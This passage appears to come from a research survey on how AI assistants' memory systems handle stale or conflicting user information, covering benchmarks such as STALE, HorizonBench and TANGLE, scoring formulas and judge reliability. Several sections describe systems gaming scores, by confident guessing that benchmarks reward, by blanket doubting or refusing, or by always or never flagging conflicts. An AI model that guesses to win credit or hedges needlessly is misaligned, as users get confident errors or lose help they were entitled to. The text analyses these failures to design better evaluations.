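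The problem began when LightMem stored the new evidence. It looked up similar notes, and the top three included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but it judged that only 3.3% of those old notes needed an update. By these figures, it revised the outdated memory in about 8 of the 400 scenarios. In the rest, the old note stayed in the store with nothing to show that the leg injury affected it, so GPT-4o mini had to make the connection when answering. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and a stronger model would probably make more of these connections, both when storing evidence and when answering.

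### Deciding at write time which memories still hold

CUPMEM moves the decision to write time. It files each memory under a life domain and a narrower slot, such as the commute within daily routine. When a new session arrives, it works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts statements that may change the user's state, such as the leg cast.
2. The software gathers old memories that the change could affect. It searches the slot for injuries, other slots that an injury could plausibly affect, such as commuting and exercise, and a limited number of candidates from the rest of the store.
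3. A language model judges each old memory. It can keep the memory, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the software supplies active memories as current facts and stale ones only as history. If the question presupposes a stale memory, the system blocks that premise.

In the cycling example, the third step should mark the bike commute as stale. The user hasn't said how he now gets to work, so his current commute is unknown. The fourth step then prevents the assistant from recommending a scenic cycling route.

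The second step most distinguishes CUPMEM from the stores described earlier. Mem0's original design compared a new fact with the most similar notes, and Graphiti compared it with related facts in its graph. A note about a leg cast has little in common with a note about a scenic ride, so a similarity search for one may never find the other. CUPMEM searches by similarity too, but it also looks for notes that the new fact could affect. Doyle's truth maintenance system did something close to this using recorded reasons, whereas CUPMEM relies on a language model to guess which beliefs depend on which.

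With GPT-4o mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises. On ordinary requests it passed only 32% for Type I and 43% for Type II, well above the plain model but below Gemini 3.1 Pro. One possible reason is that GPT-4o mini didn't turn the memories into a suitable plan. Knowing the user can't cycle isn't enough to recommend how he should travel, and the judge fails vague advice.

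The people who built the benchmark also built CUPMEM and describe it as a targeted prototype. They fixed its list of domains before the evaluation and wrote it separately from the list of topics used to generate the scenarios, but both lists cover similar parts of everyday life. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* tested the released code on medical conversations, which it treats as outside CUPMEM's intended use. It ran CUPMEM on the whole history because the medical data doesn't mark which sessions contain a conflict. If the original runs used such marks, part of CUPMEM's gain came from having the conflicting sessions identified in advance.

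Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a rival team, later provided better evidence in *TRACE*. They tested CUPMEM with a much larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, on 60 Type II scenarios. In their version, one of five cooperating agents leaves and later returns to a situation the others have changed, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. CUPMEM passed 80.6% overall, including 85% of the questions with false premises and 75% of the ordinary requests. The team's own system, TRACE, scored 58.9% overall. CUPMEM's good result is reassuring because it comes from a competitor, and it suggests that the earlier weak scores on ordinary requests were partly due to GPT-4o mini.

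CUPMEM achieved its accuracy in that test using about 2.0 million tokens per scenario, compared with 500,000 for TRACE and about 217,000 for the simpler methods, which scored 30% to 33%. Whether the extra tokens are worthwhile depends on how often changes go unannounced. On Memora, a benchmark that states the replacement information explicitly, Xiong and colleagues found that TRACE had no consistent advantage over simpler memory.

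### A system that doubts everything

All 400 scenarios in STALE contain a real change, so the benchmark has no control items. Under the published marking rules, a system that answered every question with "That may no longer be true" should pass the direct questions and probably those with false premises, since it questions the premise each time. It would fail the ordinary requests. Its overall score would be about 67%, almost the same as CUPMEM's 68.0% and well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

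CUPMEM can't be doing only this, because it scores far higher than plain GPT-4o mini on ordinary requests. But STALE can't measure how many valid memories CUPMEM wrongly retires. A control version of the test could keep the cycling history but replace the broken leg with a broken laptop, in which case the memory of the bike commute should remain valid.

Xiong and colleagues built ManBench-Return, a test with this kind of balance. The returning agent's old memory is still valid in half the cases and stale in the other half. They compared TRACE with two simple policies, starting the agent with an empty memory and restoring its old memory in full. The empty-memory policy rejected all the stale information and lost all the valid information, but its overall accuracy was still 96% to 98% across three models, so that measure barely reflected the loss. TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information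 and rejected 98% to 99% of the stale information, with overall accuracy similar to that of the simple policies.

### Do the newest models still miss implied changes?

The models that Chao and colleagues tested are now outdated. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, and its November version includes GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. It simulates 360 users, each with six months of conversations averaging about 163,000 tokens. Life events change some of a user's preferences. The conversation about an event doesn't state the new preference, though later conversations may express it.

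In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model has to choose among five replies that suit different preferences. When a preference has changed, one of the replies usually suits the old preference, so choosing it suggests that the model hasn't taken the change into account. Of the benchmark's 4,245 questions, 41% concern preferences that never changed and serve as controls.

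Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, choosing correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. Scores can fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without seeing the history, which removed any question whose right answer looked like the obvious choice.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Failure to update therefore explains only a small part of their errors. The models also had trouble finding and applying unchanged preferences.

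Li and colleagues isolated the failure better in a smaller test of 200 questions about changed preferences. They removed everything except the relevant conversations, leaving a median of about 5,300 tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, so both models could make some use of a stated change that they had failed to infer. But even with that sentence, GPT-6 Astra missed about half the questions, so inferring the change wasn't its only difficulty.

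People could usually infer the intended preference. Three annotators read the old preference and what the user said about the life event, then chose among five possible new preferences. The majority picked the intended one for 52 of 60 questions, which confirms that most questions are fair. This score can't be compared directly with the models' scores because the annotators had an easier task. They chose between short descriptions instead of full replies and didn't have to find the old preference.

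Memory and retrieval didn't help. A keyword search that returned ten messages found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for ten messages chosen at random. A message about becoming a chief executive doesn't resemble a question about being respected or liked. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% on changed preferences with Mem0 and 19.3% with the full history. The scores of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon fell to 21.5% and 42.0% when the models first took notes on the relevant conversations, even with an instruction to record changed preferences.

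A system can also infer too much from a life event. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by a large shift in two to five of those preferences. An assistant that rewrote a user's preferences after every new job or house move would usually be wrong. A test of implied change therefore needs many events that leave the old preference intact. After an event, the assistant should often ask the user whether their preferences have changed.

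## Testing responses when the evidence leaves a conflict open

HorizonBench accepts only one of five fixed replies, so a model can't earn credit for asking the user. MemConflict and STALE also have one expected conclusion per question. Such tests suit conflicts that the evidence can settle, but they reward guessing when the deciding context, date or source authority is unknown.

### Why a single right answer rewards guessing

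Suppose the city and the operator both counted Alder Street's beds on 10 November. The city got 40, the operator got 60, and a test's answer key gives 60. A system that picks one of the counts at random has a 50% chance of scoring a point, but one that reports both and suggests calling the shelter scores nothing, even though that is the decision table's recommendation.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a test marks every response right or wrong and counts an abstention as wrong, abstaining never gives the highest expected score, because whatever the model believes, at least one answer must have some chance of being right. The same is true of asking for clarification if the test gives no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found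 that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

The effect appears on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

The classic remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, then a model that is right with probability *p* should answer only when

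*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust how much risk it takes. They tested this with a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61 on ordinary accuracy, but raised it from 0.46 to 0.55 with a stated penalty of 1 point. A developer who selects methods by score would therefore keep the safeguard only when the score includes the penalty.

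Penalties work for hard questions with a known answer, but an open conflict has none to put in the answer key. Penalties also give every abstention the same score, so "I don't know" would score as well as "The city counted 40 and the operator 60, so call before you send anyone."

### Three kinds of open conflict

TANGLE, the August 2026 benchmark by Yang, Xu and colleagues, scores how well a response handles the uncertainty instead of checking it against a single answer. It contains 541 conflicts from the simulated lives of 40 people, with 13 to 15 conflicts per person.

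| Type | Number | What is unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-partitioned | 193 | Which condition applies now | Greg, a seasonal firefighter, abstains from alcohol before a day on duty and drinks moderately before a day off. He asks how to handle drinking but doesn't say whether he works tomorrow. |
| Behaviour-oscillation | 121 | Whether the current habit will last | Ethan, a retired accountant, has started logging every expense three times, and each time he stopped sooner. He asks for a budget system that he can maintain. |
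| Source-contradiction | 227 | Which source to believe | Two bank representatives told Amina, who owns a grocery shop, that she has a business account. Her accountant's printed summary lists it as personal. She asks for help getting clear confirmation. |

The examples include cases that simple rules get wrong. Greg usually abstains from Sunday to Thursday, but the day of the week alone doesn't determine whether he drinks. He drank on a Wednesday when he had Thursday off, and declined on a Friday before an early equipment check.

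Each instance has 8 to 11 core memories, most of which bear on the conflict, and six distractors from the same area of life. The requests for help sound ordinary and don't point out the conflict. In one version, the model receives all these memories directly. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has turned the same facts into conversations spread over roughly 10 to 18 months, and a memory system has to extract and retrieve them.

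### One instance, two responses

Elena is a nurse with a young daughter in daycare. She asks for help sorting out safe medication instructions between home and daycare, especially for her Tuesday and Thursday night shifts. Her memories include the following:

- The clinic's record rules out ibuprofen and approves only acetaminophen for fever.
- Elena says the paediatrician advised alternating the two drugs. She suspects the clinic mixed in the record of a child with a similar name.
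- The daycare's consent form lists only acetaminophen and mentions an earlier bad reaction to ibuprofen, which Elena disputes.
- A daycare log reports vomiting after ibuprofen, but Elena doesn't recognise the handwriting.
- The pharmacy's history shows repeated purchases of children's ibuprofen.

A poor response might read, "Keep alternating acetaminophen and ibuprofen. Your pharmacy purchases show that she tolerates both, so give the daycare the same schedule."

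A good response might be: "For now, I'd stick to acetaminophen, which every source accepts. The clinic and the daycare both list ibuprofen as unsafe for your daughter. You remember the paediatrician advising both drugs, and you think the clinic's record may include another child's notes. Your purchases fit your account, but they don't show that a doctor approved ibuprofen. Could you ask the paediatrician for the current plan in writing, and whether the ibuprofen entries are your daughter's? If they are, home and daycare should both avoid it. If they aren't, both records should be corrected before anyone gives it to her."

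TANGLE rates a response from 0 to 4 on each of five scales. Applied to these two invented responses, its rubric gives roughly these scores:

| Scale | What earns 4 points in a source contradiction | Poor | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict perception | Matching each major source to its claim | 0 | 4 |
| Causal reasoning | Comparing the credibility of several pairs of sources on more than one ground | 1 | 3 |
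| Confidence calibration | Saying what is uncertain and what would settle it, with only low-risk advice until then | 0 | 4 |
| Clarification seeking | A plan for checking, with what to do after each possible result | 0 | 4 |
| Memory faithfulness | Tracing every claim about the user to a memory and the right source | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 3 | 19 |

The wording of the scales depends on the type of conflict. For Greg, a response earns full marks for clarification only if it asks about tomorrow's duties and explains how the answer would change the advice. For Ethan, it earns full marks for perception only if it describes the cycle in numbers, such as how many times he has restarted and how long each attempt lasted.

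For 62 source contradictions about medical care or authorisation, TANGLE also labels the response safe, partial or unsafe, separately from the total. A response is partial if it recommends a potentially harmful action but includes a meaningful warning to check first. The good response to Elena is safe and the poor one is unsafe.

### Models notice the conflict and then advise as if it were settled

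Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored every response. Even when given all the memories, no model reached an average of 15 out of 20 from either judge, and every model scored lowest on clarification.

| Type of conflict | Average total, GPT-5.4 as judge | Average total, Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|
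| Context-partitioned | 14.79 | 14.96 |
| Source-contradiction | 11.92 | 11.58 |
| Behaviour-oscillation | 10.81 | 10.14 |

On oscillating behaviour, the models averaged more than 3.5 for faithfulness, about 0.7 to 1.0 for calibration and below 0.7 for clarification. They described the user's history accurately but then recommended a fixed plan, as if the history gave no reason to doubt that the plan would work. If Ethan were told to set up categories and log every purchase, for example, he would be repeating his most recent failed attempt, which lasted about ten days.

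In a test with 60 of the instances, adding six irrelevant memories lowered the models' scores by an average of about 0.6 points out of 20 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 0.9 with Opus. Perception scores fell only slightly, while scores for reasoning, calibration and clarification mostly fell more.

A total score can also hide what went wrong. Riley, a student, keeps restarting the same 30-minute piano routine and giving it up. When GPT-4o received the distractors as well, it added details such as Riley's taste for pop arrangements and printed fingering guides, but still didn't ask why the routine kept failing. GPT-5.4 gave the new response a total of 11, up from 8, mostly because the added details were true and improved the faithfulness score. Opus gave it 7, down from 9. Anyone using this rubric should therefore report the five scales separately. *MemCalib* (2026), a benchmark published a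 month later, goes further and evaluates whether a response uses each statement in memory appropriately.

### What four memory systems preserved

In the version with conversations, Yang and colleagues checked whether the notes each memory system returned still showed the whole conflict. The notes had to contain both conditions for a context conflict, the successive phases for an oscillation, and the competing claims with their sources for a source contradiction.

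| Memory system | Conflicts preserved in full |
|---|---|
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-Mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

MemOS came last on TANGLE but first on MemConflict. The two benchmarks used different conversations and models, and they also test different abilities. One supporting note can be enough to answer a MemConflict question, whereas a TANGLE question requires several notes and the relation between them, so a buyer can't infer a system's ability on one benchmark from its ability on the other.

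When the full conflict reached the model, perception and reasoning scores were similar whichever memory system had supplied it, so most of the difference between systems came from what they extracted and returned. When a system drops part of the conflict, the loss is hard to notice from the answer. In one instance, a plant supervisor first tracked his exercise with a shared app and a log on the fridge, then stopped tracking and walked alone. A store that keeps only the last preference still supports sensible, accurate advice about walking, but nothing in it suggests that the preference may not last.

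### Why fixed rules fail

Yang and colleagues also tried three rules that always choose one value: the newest behaviour for oscillations, a majority vote for context conflicts and a fixed ranking of sources for source contradictions. The vote was tied in 28.0% of the context conflicts, and a single memory decided another 43.5%. A bigger majority wouldn't have made the vote more useful, because the number of times Greg has abstained can't show whether he works tomorrow.

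For Amina's account, voting gives "business" because two representatives said so, while a ranking that favours documents gives "personal". Either answer could be out of date, since the same bank changed a neighbouring shop owner's account without notice, so she needs a written statement from the bank.

A detector that looked for opposing words in the memories, and responded cautiously when it found them, caught only 18.1% of the conflicts. Some conflicts contain no opposing words, as when Ethan's notes say that he logs every expense and, later, that he checks his balance once a week.

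Two further policies never commit to one answer. The first always asks for more information before recommending anything, and the second always lists the alternatives. Both avoid false certainty, but they don't necessarily explain why the memories disagree, and the first gives no help until the user replies. The scores of all these rules need careful interpretation, because a rule that just returns a value will inevitably lose points under a rubric that rewards calibration and questions. Yang and colleagues use the scores to describe how each rule fails, not to rank the rules.

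### Choosing an action before writing

The paper's own method, the Conflict-Aware Action Policy, splits the response into two steps. A model first reads the memories and the request, notes what is uncertain and what information is missing, and picks one of six actions. The same model then writes a response that carries out the action. The model isn't told the type of conflict. It is instructed to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm.

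| Action | How it might look at Alder Street |
|---|---|
| Commit | "60 beds." |
| Conditionalise | "60 if you count the family rooms, 40 if you don't." |
| Clarify | "Are you placing a single adult or a family?" |
| Verify | "The two counts disagree. Ask the front desk how many beds are in use." |
| Defer | "Don't send anyone until the operator confirms the count." |
| Reversible trial | "Reserve a bed there, but keep the place at the other shelter until they confirm." |

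Yang and colleagues compared this with direct answers from three of the models, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 became better calibrated and covered more of what the decision depended on, without becoming less faithful to the memories. GPT-4o improved in calibration, clarification and faithfulness, though it still did worst on oscillations. Gemini 3.1 Pro also became better calibrated, but it covered less of what mattered, so its overall score barely changed.

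The chosen actions help explain the difference. Sonnet 5 proposed a reversible trial for 68% of the oscillations and verification for 74% of the source contradictions. Gemini committed to an answer in 40% of the source contradictions, even though the evidence settles none of them. The extra step lets a model choose a suitable action, but the model still has to judge the evidence correctly. A builder should measure the gain on the model that will run the system before paying for a second call on every question.

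### Does TANGLE reward too much caution?

Every instance in TANGLE is an open conflict, so a system that treated all disagreements as open could do well on it and then refuse to accept the operator's dated notice about a new floor. A stock reply such as "Your notes disagree, please clarify" wouldn't score highly, because the rubric requires the specific claims and the missing fact. But the benchmark doesn't penalise a detailed, well-reasoned refusal to settle a conflict that the evidence does settle. A builder should also include conflicts that the evidence settles and expect the system to commit to an answer, which would also show whether the action policy picks "commit" when it should.

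The rubric also favours asking a clarifying question, because a response without one gets 0 for clarification and can't exceed 16 points. But Greg knows his own roster, so he could do well with "Don't drink if you're on duty tomorrow; if you're off, a moderate amount is fine." A question would only delay the advice. Asking matters more when a wrong assumption does damage, as in OpenAI's example of an assistant that deletes all the files when told to "clean up my desktop". An answer to Greg that covers both cases doesn't carry that risk.

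This bias doesn't account for the main result, because calibration was also poor on oscillations, and a response can earn full marks for calibration without asking anything. Separate scales also let a builder change one and keep the rest, for example by giving full clarification marks to a conditional answer that the user can apply immediately. TANGLE can't show whether the questions help, because it scores the first response and never supplies the missing fact. A second turn would test that. A simulated Greg could reply that he is on duty tomorrow, so that the final advice would have a right answer.

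The people in TANGLE are synthetic too. A language model wrote their memories to fit a chosen pattern, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often real users have conflicts like these, and the patterns may be tidier than in life. Some of the conflicts are arguably not open. In one, a custody plan initialled by both parents contradicts a co-parenting app that also lists the wrong number of children, and most people would trust the plan. The rubric partly allows for this, because a response can lean towards one source and still earn 3 of the 4 calibration points if it says the answer needs checking. One clear advantage of the synthetic data is that the conversations contain the same conflicts as the complete memories, so the team knew exactly what each memory system should have kept. Comparing the invented conflicts with unsettled ones from a system's own logs would show how realistic they are.

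Users don't seem to mind answering a few questions before they get an answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. That group was more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7), and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. But those questions were quick to answer, and nobody had to live with the decision. Amina would have to contact her bank and Elena a paediatrician, which takes more effort. For them, a response should also include what they can safely do in the meantime, as the good response to Elena does.

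The experiment also revealed a drawback that TANGLE's rubric doesn't measure. People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the response (55 seconds against 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52% against 39%). They were especially likely to accept a response whose error was in a part they had been asked about. For example, the assistant respected a user's wish to install the lock without help but chose one that would arrive a week after the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest extra checks on the parts of a response that use the user's answers. If the caseworker replies that she is placing a family, the assistant should still check that the family rooms are open on the night she needs them.

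## Scoring detection and reconciliation

A good test mixes settled conflicts, open conflicts and control items, and it needs more than one score because a system can do well on almost any single measure by responding the same way every time. Scorers should therefore read each measure below alongside another that the same behavior would lower.

| Measure | Formula | Failure it catches | How a system could game it |
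|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy, by kind of conflict | Right answers / items of that kind | Choosing the wrong claim | Apply one rule that suits the commonest kind |
| Surfaced-conflict recall | Conflict items it reports as conflicts / conflict items | Unflagged contradiction | Always report a conflict |
| False-alarm rate | Control items it reports as conflicts / control items | Needless hedging | Never report a conflict |
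| False certainty | Wrong answers given as settled / all items | Confident errors | Never commit |
| Abstention quality | Open conflicts on which it declines to choose / open conflicts | Guessing | Never commit |
| Coverage | Items it answers / all items | Excessive caution | Answer everything |
| Selective accuracy | Right answers / items it answers | Poor judgement about when to answer | Answer only the easiest items |
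| Recovery after a correction | Items with the right value after the correction / items with a correction | Silent overwriting | Ignore the first change |
| Attribution | Claims credited to the right source / claims credited to any source | Lost or muddled provenance | Name a source only when it is obvious |

Volkov and colleagues define several of these in much the same way for StateFuse.

A system can answer correctly without noticing that its sources conflict, so the tester can ask a follow-up question such as "Do your sources disagree about this?" on every item, including controls. MemConflict has a similar check for updates. Tao and colleagues found that LangMem gave the current value 49.7% of the time, but recognised the update and put the two values in the right order only 35.8% of the time.

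The number of conflict items should come from the answer key, not from the system's store. If the system has overwritten one of two conflicting values, its store no longer contains the conflict, so a count based on the store would leave out the items the system failed.

Some formulas suit only one kind of conflict. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that estimates how much the retrieved passages disagree, then answers, explains the disagreement or declines. The paper's "conflict resolution rate" counts a response only if it recognises the disagreement, summarises the competing claims and avoids overconfidence. This measure works better for open conflicts than for updates, where a correct answer such as "60, since a new floor opened this month" would probably fail because it mentions no disagreement. The paper also calculates refusal precision, the share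 of a system's refusals that the evidence justifies, which exposes a system that scores well on abstention quality by refusing everything.

Coverage and selective accuracy show whether a system abstains on the questions it would get wrong. Volkov and colleagues reran 282 MemoryAgentBench questions and report that StateFuse's bold resolver answered all of them and got 97.5% right. The cautious resolver answered 189 (67.0% coverage) and got 183 of those right (96.8% selective accuracy). False certainty fell from 2.5% to 2.1%, but only because the resolver answered less often. The error rate among the answers it gave rose from 2.5% to 3.2%, whereas useful caution would have lowered it. Two systems are easiest to compare at the same coverage, for example by adjusting each one's threshold until it answers 80% of the questions.

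A store can score well on recovery without ever having taken in the false claim. Suppose a store has 40 beds on record, and a newspaper reports 60 and later withdraws the figure. If the store ignored the article, it will still answer 40 without having recovered anything. Mem0 ignored most of the false reports in Qin and Lu's retraction test. Asking the question both before and after the correction distinguishes stores that recovered from stores that never took in the false claim.

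Attribution needs its own measure because an answer can contain every claim and still mislead. "The city counted 60 and the operator 40" reports the conflict but swaps the sources, and a scorer that checks only for the two numbers would pass it. The scorer should also count the sources the answer omits, or a system could get full marks by attributing only one claim.

### From a test score to real use

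Suppose a test has 100 conflict items and 100 controls. A system reports a conflict on 80 of the conflict items and 30 of the controls. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 30%. Its precision, the share of its reported conflicts that are real, is 80 / 110, or 73%.

Half of this test's items involve a conflict, but the share in real use may be much lower. If it is 5%, 1,000 questions would include 50 with a conflict and 950 without. The system would flag 40 of the 50 and 285 of the 950, so its precision would be 40 / 325, or about 12%. The caseworker would get about seven false warnings for every true one and would soon stop reading them.

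The odds that an alarm is right are

(share of questions with a conflict / share without) × (recall / false-alarm rate).

Here the odds are (5 / 95) × (80 / 30) = 0.14, or about one to seven. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 15%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 4% would raise it to 51%, so a builder with this system should work on false alarms first.

Published precision figures therefore don't carry over to a product where conflicts are more or less common than in the test set. In CONFLICTS, 65% of the queries that Cattan and colleagues chose involve conflicts. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over better if the test items resemble real questions.

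### How much chance affects the scores

For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent items, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

In the example, this gives 72% to 88% for recall and 21% to 39% for the false-alarm rate. With both uncertainties included, precision in real use could be about 9% to 16%, even if exactly 5% of questions involve a conflict.

The formula is unreliable for observed rates near 0% or 100%. If a system raises no false alarms on 100 controls, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, with 80% recall and conflicts in 5% of questions, about four in ten alarms would be false. A test may therefore need several times as many controls as conflict items.

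Conflict items are also seldom independent. Five conflicts from one shelter directory share its layout, date and publisher, and if extraction loses the date, the system may fail all five. Questions about one simulated user share a history and a way of talking. The formula given earlier for dependent sources applies here too. If items come in groups of *m* and the results within a group have correlation *ρ*, then *n* items are worth about

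*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose the 100 conflict items come from 20 directories, five from each, and the correlation is 0.3. They are worth about 45 independent items, and the interval for recall widens to between 68% and 92%.

MemConflict has 1,492 questions about only 12 users. If results for the same user had a correlation of 0.1, those questions would provide about as much information as 112 independent ones. Adding more questions about the same users would hardly help, because at that correlation the limit for 12 users is the equivalent of 120 independent questions. STALE has a milder version of this problem, since its 1,200 questions cover 400 scenarios, with three questions each.

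The simplest remedy is to resample whole groups. Software draws 20 times at random from the 20 directories, allowing repeats, keeps every item from each directory drawn, and recalculates the score. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Yang and colleagues used a version of this to measure how much irrelevant memories hurt on TANGLE, keeping all the results for each conflict together. With as few as 12 groups, the intervals tend to be too narrow, so adding users is better than refining the statistics. To compare two systems, the software should resample the difference between their scores on the same items.

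### What the judge needs to see

Software can check a short answer such as "60" against an answer key, but it can't easily assess whether a paragraph reports a disagreement fairly. Most benchmarks use a judge model for that, and the mistakes it can catch depend on the information it is given.

In CONFLICTS, the judge of expected behaviour receives the question, the class of conflict, the behaviour expected for that class, a few good and bad examples, and the response. It doesn't receive the search results, so it can't check whether a debate described in the response exists in the sources. Cattan and colleagues use a separate grounding check for that.

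TANGLE's judge sees the same memories as the model, with the distractors labelled, and must quote the decisive words of the response before scoring it on each scale. The judge also sees a note on the missing fact, which it may use only when scoring clarification. In STALE, Chao and colleagues have the judge compare each response with the facts of the scenario instead of a reference answer, because a reference answer might bias the judge towards one wording.

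*EvidentialRAG* gives its judge the evidence and the competing claims, which is sensible, but also the route the system chose, such as "conflict-aware answer" or "abstention". Testers should leave the route out, because including it may make the judge more likely to rate the response as doing what that route requires.

For Alder Street, the judge should see the question and its date, each claim with its source and date, the expected response, and the answer key's lists of right, outdated and blended answers. It shouldn't see the name of the system being tested.

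### Checking the judge against people

Some benchmarks that are not about conflicting sources also include useful checks. *AMA-Bench* (2026) tests agents' memory of long histories, *AuthTrace* (2026) tests how systems gather evidence from one author's writings, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests answers to questions about statutes.

| Source | Type of mark | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
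| Cattan and colleagues (CONFLICTS) | Pass or fail | Judge and people | 89% |
| Chao and colleagues (STALE) | Pass or fail | Judge and people | 95.8% |
| *AMA-Bench* | Right or wrong | Judge and people | 92.7% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Right or wrong | Judge and people | 88.3% |
| *AuthTrace* | 0 to 3 | Judge and one person | Correlation of 0.78 |
| Yang and colleagues (TANGLE) | 0 to 4 on each scale | Two people | 59.1% exact, 85.8% within a point |
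| Yang and colleagues (TANGLE) | 0 to 20 in total | Two judges | Correlation of 0.84 |

For MemConflict, people reviewed the model's marks, and the published scores use the reviewed versions.

These figures are not a ranking of the judges. Pass-or-fail marks are easier to agree on than a five-point scale, and *AuthTrace* found that its judge and its annotator differed mainly over partial credit. TANGLE's two figures don't compare a judge with a person. Some samples are also small. The 89% for CONFLICTS comes from 100 examples, so the true figure could plausibly be between 83% and 95%.

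Raw agreement also includes luck. If 90% of responses deserve to pass, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. A *κ* of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. From the figures in *Beyond Case Law*, the judge's *κ* with people works out at about 0.74, whereas two people reached 0.88 with each other.

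That judge's errors were also lopsided. It failed 15% of the answers that people accepted but passed only 3% of those they rejected. As a result, it put accuracy at 62.1% when people put it at 72.0%. If a checked sample shows that a judge passes a share *a* of good responses and a share *b* of bad ones, a builder can correct its pass rate *j*:

true pass rate = (*j* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

By the same formula, judge errors shrink real differences. If a judge misclassifies 11% of good responses and 11% of bad ones, a true gain of 10 points appears as 7.8 points.

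The correction is safe only if the judge errs equally often on every system, and its error rate may well differ between systems that hedge differently. *EvidentialRAG* is one of the few studies to check a judge specifically on conflicting evidence. Two annotators labelled whether each of 200 responses recognised the conflict, and they agreed closely (*κ* = 0.85). The study corrected only its own system's conflict resolution rate, which fell from 52.5% to 51.2%. The best of the other systems scored 35.2%, so the ranking is probably sound, but closer scores would need a correction for every system.

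On TANGLE, the two annotators disagreed most about contradictory sources, the cases closest to conflicting documents. They were within a point of each other on 80.5% of those scores, compared with 91.3% for context-dependent preferences. A builder who checks a judge only on easy items will therefore overestimate its reliability.

### When judges share their mistakes

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses. They made ten judges by pairing each of five open models with two prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent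 judges.

Treating every vote as separate evidence can make noise look like a real difference. In one set of simulated comparisons, each with 100 items and ten votes per item, a test that counted all 1,000 votes separately found a significant difference 79% of the time, while a test that counted each item once found one 52% of the time. The data did not involve conflicting sources, but the same arithmetic applies to any panel of judges.

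Mixing strong and weak judges reduced their shared errors, but whether it improved the verdicts depended on the dataset. On one dataset, a panel of six leading models and five open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On another, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Comparing the panels on a few hundred human-marked items would show which is better for a given test.

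The choice of judge can also change a result, as Khatri and colleagues found when they reran the CONFLICTS experiment. A judge may favour its own answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the judge for CONFLICTS and its highest-scoring model. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) also used one of the models it tested as the judge, but had two other models mark all 16,800 answers again. For numbers, dates, sets and names, the judge and fixed rules gave nearly the same accuracy (47.3% and 46.8%).

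### Long and hedged answers

Evidence about how judges treat long or hedged responses to conflicts is mostly indirect. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* sometimes failed answers that were correct but brief, which favours systems that write more. In the TANGLE example about Riley's piano practice, extra personal details raised one judge's total but not the other's. The score for a hedged response also depends heavily on the marking rules, as with STALE.

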